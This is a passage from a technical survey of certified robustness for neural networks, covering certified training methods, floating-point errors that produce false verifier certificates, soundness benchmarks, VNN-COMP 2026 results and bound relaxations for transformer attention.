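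They propose two reasons. One is that the bound can jump when a weight changes slightly. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, and a neuron computes z = x + w and h = ReLU(z), with output h + 1. For w near 0, the true minimum output is 1. If w is just below 0, CROWN uses the lower line h ≥ 0 and gives a lower bound of 1. If w is just above 0, it switches to h ≥ z and the bound drops to about 0. The gradient on one side of the jump gives no information about the other side.

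The other reason, which they call sensitivity, is how irregularly the bound can vary between jumps. If the first layer's weights move by an amount δ in a fixed direction, the IBP bound is piecewise linear in δ. But DeepZ's slope u/(u − l) is a ratio of two quantities that both depend on δ, and later layers add and multiply such ratios. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000 in the worst case. Such functions can have many local minima in which gradient descent gets stuck.

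IBP gave the highest certified accuracy in five of the six combinations of dataset and network. In the sixth, CROWN-IBP reached 41.1% and IBP 40.4%. This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the relaxations differ in many ways.

A more direct test was to loosen IBP by widening each interval before every ReLU. In one version the extra width was constant, and in the others it jumped up and down as the weights changed. The versions with jumps were about equally tight, and all were tighter than the constant one. At one setting, the constant version gave 73% certified accuracy. The version with few jumps gave 78%, the one with more gave 68%, and the one with the most gave 11%, about what a network would get by always predicting the same digit. When the extra width was very small, the jumps made no difference.

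Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but none of the modified versions beat IBP. Removing one defect often created another. For example, fixing CROWN's lower slope at 1 stops the lower bound from switching between lines but makes it jump when a neuron turns off completely.

Smoothing the loss should help if its shape is the obstacle, and *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) reports that it does. Even so, Mao and colleagues consider interval bounds the most effective for training.

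### Mixing attacks and intervals

The true worst-case loss lies between the loss at an adversarial example and the loss on the IBP bounds. Several newer methods train on a value between these two losses.

SABR, from 2023, first runs an attack to find a bad input. It then applies IBP to a small box around that input instead of the whole ball. The radius of the box is λε, where λ is a fixed fraction. MTL-IBP, from 2024, adds the two losses:

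(1 − α) · L(adversarial example) + α · L(IBP bounds).

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and setting α = 1 gives IBP training. A variant called CC-IBP averages the margins instead and computes the loss from that average.

For the original small network at radius 1, the losses are:

| Training method | Margin in the loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial, attack at (2, −1) | 0.5 | 0.47 |
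| MTL-IBP, α = 0.1 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.52 |
| SABR, λ = 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| IBP | −0.5 | 0.97 |

The SABR and MTL-IBP losses are not guaranteed to be upper bounds on the worst-case loss. The certificates are still valid because a sound verifier computes them separately after training.

Mao and colleagues reimplemented the main methods with the same seven-layer architecture, tuned them all, and certified the networks with a branch-and-bound verifier. Ordinary training gave 91.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.0% on TinyImageNet. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

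| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 88.7%, about 0%, 72.4% | 78.7%, about 0%, 35.9% | 46.8%, about 0%, 33.2% |
| IBP | 67.5%, 56.0%, 56.1% | 48.5%, 35.3%, 35.5% | 26.8%, 19.8%, 19.8% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6%, 57.1%, 57.3% | 48.3%, 32.6%, 32.8% | 28.4%, 22.1%, 22.3% |
| SABR | 77.9%, 63.6%, 65.6% | 52.7%, 35.3%, 36.1% | 30.6%, 21.0%, 21.2% |
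| MTL-IBP | 78.8%, 64.4%, 67.7% | 54.3%, 35.4%, 36.0% | 36.0%, 27.7%, 28.5% |

The "about 0%" entries are rough estimates, because the verifier tried only ten images per network and certified none within 1,000 seconds each. De Palma's attack-trained TinyImageNet network had a certified accuracy of 17.4% on 500 images.

Mixing attacks into training helps most at small radii. At 2/255, MTL-IBP improves on IBP by 11 percentage points in clean accuracy and 8 in certified accuracy. At 8/255, the gains are 6 points in clean accuracy and almost zero in certified accuracy.

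The improvement at small radii comes from constraining the weights less. Mao and colleagues used a linear approximation of each network to measure how close the IBP bounds were to the exact ones. At small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest IBP bounds, and branch and bound compensated for this looseness after training. At large radii, certified accuracy was not clearly related to tightness, and the IBP bounds were much tighter overall.

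### Learning from an attack-trained teacher

Attack-trained networks have better clean accuracy than certified ones. In 2026, two papers used attack-trained networks as teachers for distillation, which trains a student network to imitate some of the teacher's internal values or outputs.

De Palma added a distillation term to CC-IBP. The term compares the values in the last hidden layer of the two networks. The teacher receives the clean image, while the student's values combine an adversarial example with IBP bounds, in the same proportions as in the CC-IBP loss. The averages over six training runs were:

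| Dataset and radius | Clean, without teacher | Clean, with teacher | Certified, without teacher | Certified, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.8% | 81.6% | 63.5% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.1% | 55.2% | 34.9% | 35.1% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.3% | 43.9% | 26.5% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.4% | 28.6% | 13.6% | 14.1% |

The teacher for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was the network with a certified accuracy of only 1.2%, so a student can benefit from a teacher that is nearly impossible to certify. Teachers trained only on clean images gave worse results.

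Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compare the teacher's and student's class probabilities instead of their hidden values. Their method, AD-CERT, replaces the attack term in MTL-IBP's loss with the difference between the teacher's probabilities on the clean image and the student's on an adversarial example. The IBP term does not involve the teacher. In a common test setup, they report up to 5.4 percentage points more certified accuracy than with distillation on hidden values.

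### Accuracy in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, which Konstantin Kaulen built from six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
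|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Seven layers | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Seven layers, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Seven layers | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Seven layers, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Seven layers | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Seven layers, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

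Of the 60,000 verification tasks, 2,994 timed out. At radius 2/255, these timeouts make it impossible to tell which CIFAR-10 network is more robust. If every image that timed out were robust, the narrower network's certified accuracy would rise to 72.6% and the wide network's to 74.6%. At 8/255, too few tasks timed out to make much difference.

For the competition, Kaulen chose ten images per network, including three on which verification had timed out and three on which it had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. He argues that verification time is becoming a bottleneck, because better training has little practical use if nobody can prove the resulting guarantees.

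### How researchers compare the methods

Every method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so a comparison based on one network per method depends on the settings each researcher chose. Kaulen and colleagues looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of results where neither accuracy can improve without the other falling. They used an automatic search to try 300 combinations of settings per method and benchmark. To save time, they estimated certified accuracy with fast incomplete verifiers during the search and ran α,β-CROWN only on the most promising networks.

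The search nearly always found better results than earlier papers had reported. For CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy rose by almost 6 percentage points over the best published result. SABR gave the highest clean accuracies, and MTL-IBP had the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. At radius 8/255, IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all contributed to the combined front and differed little. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled.

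Mao and colleagues had already found that better tuning shrinks the advantage of newer methods. On MNIST at radius 0.3, published results implied that IBP left 8% more images uncertified than the best newer method. After they tuned both, the difference was 2.5%. They also corrected errors in how earlier programs handled normalisation during training. But they tuned for certified accuracy alone, and Kaulen and colleagues say this considerably reduced clean accuracy on some benchmarks.

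Tuning can matter as much as a new loss function. The narrower MTL-IBP network in the competition has higher clean and certified accuracy at 2/255 than De Palma's distilled networks, although it was trained without a teacher network. The comparison is inexact because De Palma averaged over several runs and allowed less verification time.

Researchers commonly choose settings by their results on the test images, which makes the final figures too optimistic. Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main experiments so that their results would be comparable with earlier work. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a separate validation set, every front was worse. They also found that cutting the verification limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image did not change the CIFAR-10 fronts, and for MTL-IBP at 2/255 it reduced verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

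### Is the loss of clean accuracy inherent?

Robustness itself accounts for part of the drop in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training for radius 8/255 lowers clean accuracy from 91% to 79%. The best network in the competition benchmark for that radius reaches 57%, so making the network certifiable lowers accuracy by about another 22 points. At 2/255, adversarial training lowers it by about 3 points and certifiability by another 5. These are rough comparisons because the networks were trained differently, and the adversarially trained ones may be less robust than they appear under attack.

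A better verifier could recover little of this at 8/255. The IBP-trained network has a certified accuracy of 35.3% and an accuracy under attack of 35.5%, so the verifier already certifies nearly every prediction that could be robust, and any larger gain would require a more accurate network.

The classification task does not seem to require such a large loss of accuracy. People can still recognise a photograph after a change of 8/255, so an accurate and robust classifier should be possible. The theorem of Baader and colleagues implies that a large enough ReLU network could then approximate this classifier with nearly exact interval bounds, though training may not find such a network. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the loss has almost disappeared. Mao and colleagues report 99.2% clean accuracy for MTL-IBP, compared with 99.5% for ordinary training.

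The results at 8/255 instead suggest that current methods are limited. Widening the network did not help in the competition benchmark, and well-tuned IBP training, which dates from 2018, is still competitive with its successors. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited at this radius, because 1-Lipschitz architectures do better there.

Mao and colleagues compared six certified training methods on MNIST at radius 0.3 and found 452 of 10,000 test images that none of the trained networks could certify. If the networks had failed independently, there would have been almost none. Mao and colleagues suggest that each image has its own intrinsic difficulty, but all six methods use interval bounds, so the shared failures could also reflect a weakness the methods share.

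## Rounding errors and bugs in verifiers

The certificates described so far assume that networks compute with exact real numbers. Deployed networks use floating point, which rounds to a limited number of digits after almost every operation. Most verifiers use floating point too, and they can also contain bugs. A prediction can therefore change inside a certified ball. In the known cases, rounding caused this only at tiny radii, for inputs that barely received a certificate, or in networks built to exploit rounding errors.

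### When the order of a sum matters

The common 32-bit format, float32, stores 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100 million it can represent only multiples of 8, so the order of a sum can change its result:

- (100,000,000 + 2) − 100,000,000 = 0, because the first sum rounds to 100,000,000;
- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 2 = 2.

Suppose we replace the constant 2.5 in the small network's margin with 0.5 + 2 + 100,000,000 − 100,000,000. In real arithmetic the margin stays the same, so the prediction at (1, 0) is still robust at radius 1. But if a computer adds 2 to 100,000,000 first, the 2 is lost to rounding and the margin becomes h1 − h2 + 0.5. This is 0.5 at (1, 0) but −1.5 at (2, −1), which lies in the certified ball. A computer that cancels the two large numbers first gets the correct margins.

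Ordinary networks do not contain such numbers, but their layers add up hundreds or thousands of products, in an order that depends on the processor and software library. Some libraries also use the Winograd algorithm, which computes convolutions faster but with larger rounding errors.

### False certificates

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for misclassified images inside certified balls. They used MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, and proceeded as follows:

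1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify only just certifies it.
2. Use MIPVerify to find an input in the ball whose margin is almost the lowest possible.
3. Change that input's pixels at random, by up to 0.0000002 at a time, until rounding makes the margin negative.

They tried 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images on each of five convolution implementations and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd implementation accounted for 32 of these successes, and each of the others for between 8 and 18.

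Looser bounds give some accidental protection against false certificates. CROWN, whose bounds are looser, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. But Jia and Rinard built another network for which CROWN issued a false certificate. They warn against certifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because the rounding error may exceed the difference.

Rounding inside the verifier can hide much larger faults. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network in which one neuron adds a huge number, its negative and 1. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets the correct sum. MIPVerify's solver loses the 1 to rounding and treats the neuron as always off, so its analysis leaves out one of the two classes. They tried 8,500 versions of this network with three solvers, and MIPVerify issued a false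 certificate every time.

Such huge weights are easy to spot, so Zombori and colleagues spread them over many layers. With 50 layers, an average weight of about 2 is enough. They also attached the construction to an MNIST classifier as a backdoor that activates when the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05. A very small random change to the weights defeats this attack, because the large numbers no longer cancel. However, Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks are possible.

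Careful arithmetic inside the verifier would also stop this attack, but it would not help with the altered small network above. That network's certificate is correct in real arithmetic, and the fault appears only on a computer that adds in the wrong order. Other researchers have since used this gap between real and computer arithmetic to design networks that misbehave only in a particular deployment environment and provably fool every sound verifier the researchers knew of.

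### How serious the problem is

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested a Lipschitz certifier that computes with exact fractions, so only rounding in the network could make its certificates false. For float32 networks run in the ordinary way, a search found false certificates at ℓ2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. With 16-bit numbers, the radii were between 0.0004 and 0.009, still far below the usual test radii.

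Murray then looked for false certificates that would matter to a user, using unmodified test images, standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, and perturbed images that an 8-bit file could store. Murray found none on the three networks tested, which classify MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (small images of clothing).

An attacker who can choose a network's weights can make the certifier issue false certificates. Murray added a million to every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. Clean accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates for Fashion MNIST and at least 370 for CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of that network's certificates.

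The risk therefore depends largely on who supplied the network. For someone who trains a network and runs it in float32, rounding is a minor concern. An authority that certifies other people's networks has more reason to worry, because a supplier could exploit rounding deliberately.

### Accounting for rounding

A verifier can allow for its own errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. To cover the deployed network as well, it must widen the bounds by the largest rounding error the network could make. For a sum of n products, added in any order, this error is at most

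((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × the sum of the products' absolute values,

apart from a tiny term for numbers near zero. The constant u is 2⁻²⁴ for float32 and 2⁻¹¹ for the 16-bit format float16. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, the factor in front is 0.018% in float32 but 348% in float16, which makes the bound useless.

DeepZ and DeepPoly allow for rounding in this way. PyRAT's developers say in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it is also sound for floating point. They claim this only for CPUs, though, and PyRAT uses GPUs for large networks. Allowing for rounding can also prevent a verifier from issuing many certificates. In Murray's tests, the float32 version of GPUPoly, which runs DeepPoly on a GPU, certified almost nothing on four of five networks.

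Such guarantees hold only for the kind of implementation the verifier assumes. Jia and Rinard point out that switching to Winograd convolutions or lower-precision hardware can invalidate a guarantee. They suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large enough compared with the rounding error, rounding each result to the nearest multiple removes the error completely. However, researchers know less about training and verifying such networks.

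Murray adapts Lipschitz certificates to floating point. A larger Lipschitz constant would not be enough, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The new check therefore keeps the exact network's constant K and subtracts the rounding errors separately:

m̂(x) − E₀ − Kε − E₁ > 0.

Here m̂(x) is the margin that the deployed network computes at x, E₀ bounds its error at x, and E₁ bounds its error anywhere in the ball. Subtracting E₀ from m̂(x) gives a lower bound on the exact margin at x. Subtracting Kε extends this bound to the whole ball, and subtracting E₁ turns it into a bound on the computed margin. In the altered small network, a single addition near 100 million can be wrong by 4, which is more than the margin at (1, 0), so the check correctly fails.

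The next table shows how much this lowers certified accuracy. The last column uses tighter error bounds, which Murray obtained by also running each network in 64-bit arithmetic. HIGGS is a particle physics dataset, and EMNIST-ByClass contains handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes.

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Ignoring the network's rounding | Allowing for rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
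| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 0.3 | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

The CIFAR-10 and EMNIST networks have the same architecture, so network size does not explain the large loss on CIFAR-10. The error bounds grow with the size of the numbers in the network, while Kε grows with the radius. CIFAR-10 inputs are about 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST.

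The method rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and each check takes a few milliseconds. It certified nothing in float16, and it covers only fully connected networks whose activation functions add no rounding error, which allows ReLU but excludes sigmoid and tanh.

### Machine-checked programs and proofs

A verifier that uses exact arithmetic can still give wrong answers if it has a bug. One remedy is to prove that the program is correct and have a computer check the proof. Tobler and colleagues did this for the exact-fraction certifier that Murray tested. Calculating with exact fractions is slow. Bounding the norm of the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network took tens of hours. Murray replaced most of that calculation with 64-bit arithmetic and tracked the rounding error, which cut the time for the whole network to 19.5 seconds.

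A machine-checked proof applies only when its assumptions hold. The proof for Tobler and colleagues' certifier assumes that the network computes in real arithmetic, so the false certificates do not contradict it. Murray's machine-checked proofs do cover floating point, but they verify the method and not the Python program that implements it.

Another remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check. For the small network at radius 1, such a proof could list the range [−1, 3] for both neurons and the lower slope 0.75. A checker would only need to confirm the ranges and repeat a few multiplications and additions to reach the bound of 0.25. A bug in the verifier could then produce a proof that fails the check, but it could not produce a false certificate.

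After branch and bound, the proof must also list every case and show that together they cover the ball, so it can become very long. The checker also needs reliable arithmetic, and the proof applies only to the network computed in exact arithmetic unless it includes bounds on rounding. The organisers of the 2026 competition name such proofs as a long-term goal but do not yet require them.

A less demanding precaution is to run the network on sample inputs and check that every neuron stays within its computed bounds. If a verifier computed an upper bound of 2 for h1 in the small network, the input (2, 1), where h1 = 3, would expose the error. The verifier ACT includes a test of this kind. Passing the test does not prove that a verifier is free of bugs.

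### Tests with known answers

For most benchmarks, nobody knows the right answers. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) points out that when no verifier finds a counterexample, there may be no way to tell whether a claim of robustness is sound. The paper introduced SoundnessBench, a set of problems with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. A verifier that certifies one of these problems must be wrong.

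The 2026 competition used 60 SoundnessBench problems, some with hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39 and PyRAT 7. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, CORA and NeuralSAT each certified 14 problems without a penalty.

SAT ReLU, another set of problems in the competition, consists of networks built from logical formulas, much as in the proof that exact verification is NP-complete. Its creator generated 50 satisfiable formulas and 50 unsatisfiable ones, so the right answer is known for all 100 networks. Four verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, solved every problem.

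### Incorrect results in the 2026 competition

On the other benchmarks, the organisers can catch a false certificate only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample, and rounding can make it unclear whether a counterexample is valid. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits within a small tolerance. This in effect enlarged the perturbation ball, so one verifier could correctly certify the original ball while another found a counterexample just outside it.

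Under the 2026 rule, the input must meet its limits exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program:

- If the computed output also meets the conditions for a counterexample exactly, the result is correct and disproves any certificate for the same problem.
- If the output misses those conditions by at most 0.0001, the verifier still receives full points, but the result does not count against other verifiers.

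This makes the decisions repeatable, but the standard program also rounds, so borderline cases still depend on how it does the arithmetic.

Verifiers earned 10 points for a correct result and lost 150 for an incorrect one. The following counts cover the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. They include missing counterexamples and wrong answers, so they are not counts of false certificates.

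| Verifier | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Where they arose |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmark sets, with 661 on sentence classification |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classification, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classification, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on shifted MNIST digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
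| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Some of Agate's incorrect results came from a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. SobolBox can report that a property holds after only sampling and searching the inputs, and its developer calls such results unsound. The other five verifiers had no incorrect results. One of them was Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

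A verifier that receives no penalties may still be unsound. ACT certified all 200 robustness problems in a benchmark of small vision transformers, while the next best verifier, α,β-CROWN, certified 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full points. But the benchmark's creators had removed most problems with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

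## How large a network can be certified

No single number of parameters marks the limit. In 2026, α,β-CROWN certified predictions of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but it failed on 77 of 200 problems with transformer image classifiers of only about 70,000 parameters. Transformers are much harder to bound. The number of input entries that may change, the perturbation radius and how the network was trained often matter more than the number of parameters.

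### Memory, looseness and splitting

A verifier can compute a bound only if it has enough time and memory. VGG-16's first hidden layer has 64 × 224 × 224 neurons, or about 3.2 million, and its input has 150,528 values. Storing one 32-bit coefficient for each pair of neuron and input value would take 1.9 terabytes, about 80 times the memory of a 24-gigabyte GPU. Nearly all of these coefficients are zero, because each first-layer neuron depends only on a 3 × 3 patch of the image, and a verifier can skip the zeros. Neurons in deeper layers depend on larger parts of the image, so fewer of their coefficients are zero.

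A bound can also be too loose to prove anything, however quickly the verifier computes it. Bounds tend to get looser as depth, width and radius increase. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) ran CROWN on small transformers that tell handwritten zeros from ones. The average lower bound on the margin was 1.9 at ℓ∞ radius 0.02, −8.3 at radius 0.03 and −74.5 at radius 0.05. Most of that drop came from looseness in the bound, because a tighter method proved an average lower bound of −2.1 at radius 0.05.

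Splitting into cases can remove the looseness, but the number of cases can double with every unstable neuron. Reluplex never finished some of its proofs for the small ACAS Xu networks. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 problems on these networks with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. But α,β-CROWN timed out on 14% of the test images for a wide CIFAR-10 network trained for certification.

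LipNeXt could grow to 2 billion parameters because its Lipschitz certificates require neither bounds on hidden neurons nor splitting.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, the annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition, runs verifiers on the same problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Many of the properties concern the robustness of image classifiers, but others concern power grids, aircraft maintenance or malware detection. Researchers propose sets of problems, and the participating teams vote on them. Sets with votes from at least half of the teams form the main track, and the others form an extended track.

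The organisers run all the verifiers on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Teams can choose a machine with 64 processor cores and no GPU, or one with fewer cores and a GPU. Ten of the thirteen verifiers in 2026 used a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. The organisers scale the points in each set of problems so that the best verifier gets 100, so a set of 12 problems counts as much as one of 1,080.

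The main track in 2026 had 24 sets with 3,373 problems. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, it had 16 sets, and α,β-CROWN won against six other verifiers. It won again in 2026:

| Place | Verifier | Score, out of 2,400 | Problems settled | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
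| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the problems. But almost a third of them came from one set of sentence classification problems, on networks with about 4,000 parameters. Without that set, its share was 91%. It also settled all 245 problems in the extended track. Teams could tune their programs for each set, so someone applying the same verifier to a new network may get worse results.

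Vibecheck, the verifier created in two months with Claude Code, came second. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, mostly used the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines known methods, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and α-CROWN's slope optimisation, with a branch-and-bound program for GPUs that its developers think may be new. It earned the top score, alone or jointly, in 15 of the 24 sets. An older verifier from the same group, nnenum, came eleventh.

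With AI assistance, building a near-leading verifier thus no longer takes years of expert work. Vibecheck also got stuck on the same sets as α,β-CROWN, mainly the vision transformers, the CIFAR-100 networks and the networks trained for certification. This suggests that the obstacle there is the methods the two programs share rather than the quality of their implementations.

### How much plain linear bounds settle

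Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately basic verifier called SuperSimple. It first runs an attack. If the attack finds no counterexample, it computes CROWN bounds and then α-CROWN bounds, and stops if neither proves the property. It never splits a problem into cases, and it ran without a GPU.

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27% as many properties. Its results varied greatly between benchmark sets. On malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters, it settled 149 of 150 problems. On ACAS Xu, whose networks have about 13,000 parameters, it proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139.

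It proved nothing on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet or the vision transformers. Those sets exclude images that CROWN or a similar method could certify, so the overall figure of 27% understates how often plain linear bounds succeed on ordinary test images.

### Parameters, inputs and network type

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* gives the size of most networks and the number of input entries that can vary. The last three columns show how many problems each verifier settled.

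| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 | 178 | 35 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 158 | 33 |
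| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 36 | 22 | 0 |
| Malware classifiers | 0.1 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 | 150 | 148 | 149 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 111 | 0 |

The lattice networks are easy to verify for their size because many of their weights are zero and they have only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the input square into small pieces. The traffic sign classifiers are hard because their activations can only be −1 or 1, so a tiny change in a neuron's input can flip its output. α,β-CROWN settled 36 problems on these classifiers, all by finding counterexamples, and no verifier proved any prediction robust.

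For VGG-16, the perturbations ranged from one pixel to all 150,528 pixel values. If only one value can change, at most 9 × 64 = 576 of the 3.2 million neurons in the first layer can vary, and the verifier can compute the rest exactly. α,β-CROWN also proved the properties in which every value could change, but the description of the set does not include the radii, and even a ball with 150,528 dimensions is easy to certify if small enough.

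One of the two vision transformers has two layers and divides a CIFAR-10 image into 4 patches, and the other has three layers and divides it into 16. The radius was 1/255, a single intensity step, and each problem had a 100-second time limit. Only ACT certified more of these images than α,β-CROWN, and some of ACT's certificates may be false.

The figures in the table are not certified accuracies, because the dataset's creators had filtered the images. The comparison with VGG-16 is therefore rough, but VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters.

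### Why attention is hard to bound

A transformer represents each token, such as a word or an image patch, as a vector. Its attention layers let the tokens exchange information. From each token's vector, a layer computes three others by affine functions: a query q, a key k and a value v. For vectors of length d, it then computes:

- the score sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, which measures how well token j matches token i's query;
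- the weight pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ)/Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ), an operation called softmax, which makes token i's weights positive and their sum 1;
- the output oᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼvⱼ, a weighted average of the values.

In a feedforward network, the weights are fixed numbers, so only the activation functions need a relaxation. In attention, a perturbation of the input changes both factors of qᵢ·kⱼ and both factors of pᵢⱼvⱼ, so these products need a relaxation too. The number of these products grows with the square of the text's length. For 20 tokens and vectors with 512 entries in total, one layer has about 410,000 of them.

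Suppose q lies between q_L and q_U, and k between k_L and k_U. Neither q − q_L nor k − k_L can be negative, so their product cannot be negative either. Multiplying it out gives

qk ≥ k_L·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_L.

The same argument with q_U − q and k_U − k gives a second lower bound:

qk ≥ k_U·q + q_U·k − q_U·k_U.

Multiplying one factor of each kind gives two upper bounds. All four bounds are linear, so backward substitution can use them. The error of the first lower bound is (q − q_L)(k − k_L). Doubling both ranges therefore quadruples the largest error, which helps explain why bounds on transformers deteriorate quickly as the radius grows.

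If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, for example, the two lower bounds on the product qk are −q − k − 1 and q + k − 1. At q = k = 1 the product is 1, so the second bound is exact, while the first gives −3. The two bounds swap values at q = k = −1, where the product is also 1.

A method from 2020, CROWN-BaF, always uses the first lower bound. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use both. The larger of two bounds P₁ and P₂ equals

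P₁ + ReLU(P₂ − P₁).

Replacing the ReLU with its lower line αz turns this into (1 − α)P₁ + αP₂, which is valid for every α from 0 to 1. The verifier can then choose α as it would for an ordinary ReLU. One version of the method uses CROWN's rule and sets each α to 0 or 1. The other adjusts every α by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does.

Liu and colleagues tested ten sentiment classifiers with one to six layers, including two versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. The largest classifier had roughly 9 million weights in its layers. They allowed one word's vector to move within an ℓ1 ball and searched for the largest radius that each method could certify.

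With one layer, the new bounds made little difference. With six layers, gradient steps increased the certified radius by a factor of up to 3.6, and the simple rule by up to 1.8. On TinyBERT, the largest increase was by a factor of about 2.7. The gradient version did worse than CROWN-BaF on only one of 1,400 tasks, but it was much slower. On short film reviews, it took 16 minutes on average to find the radius for the six-layer model, compared with 11 seconds for CROWN-BaF.

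### Exact bounds for softmax

Softmax is hard to bound because every weight depends on all the scores. A verifier could bound each weight separately, but would then lose the constraint that the weights sum to 1.

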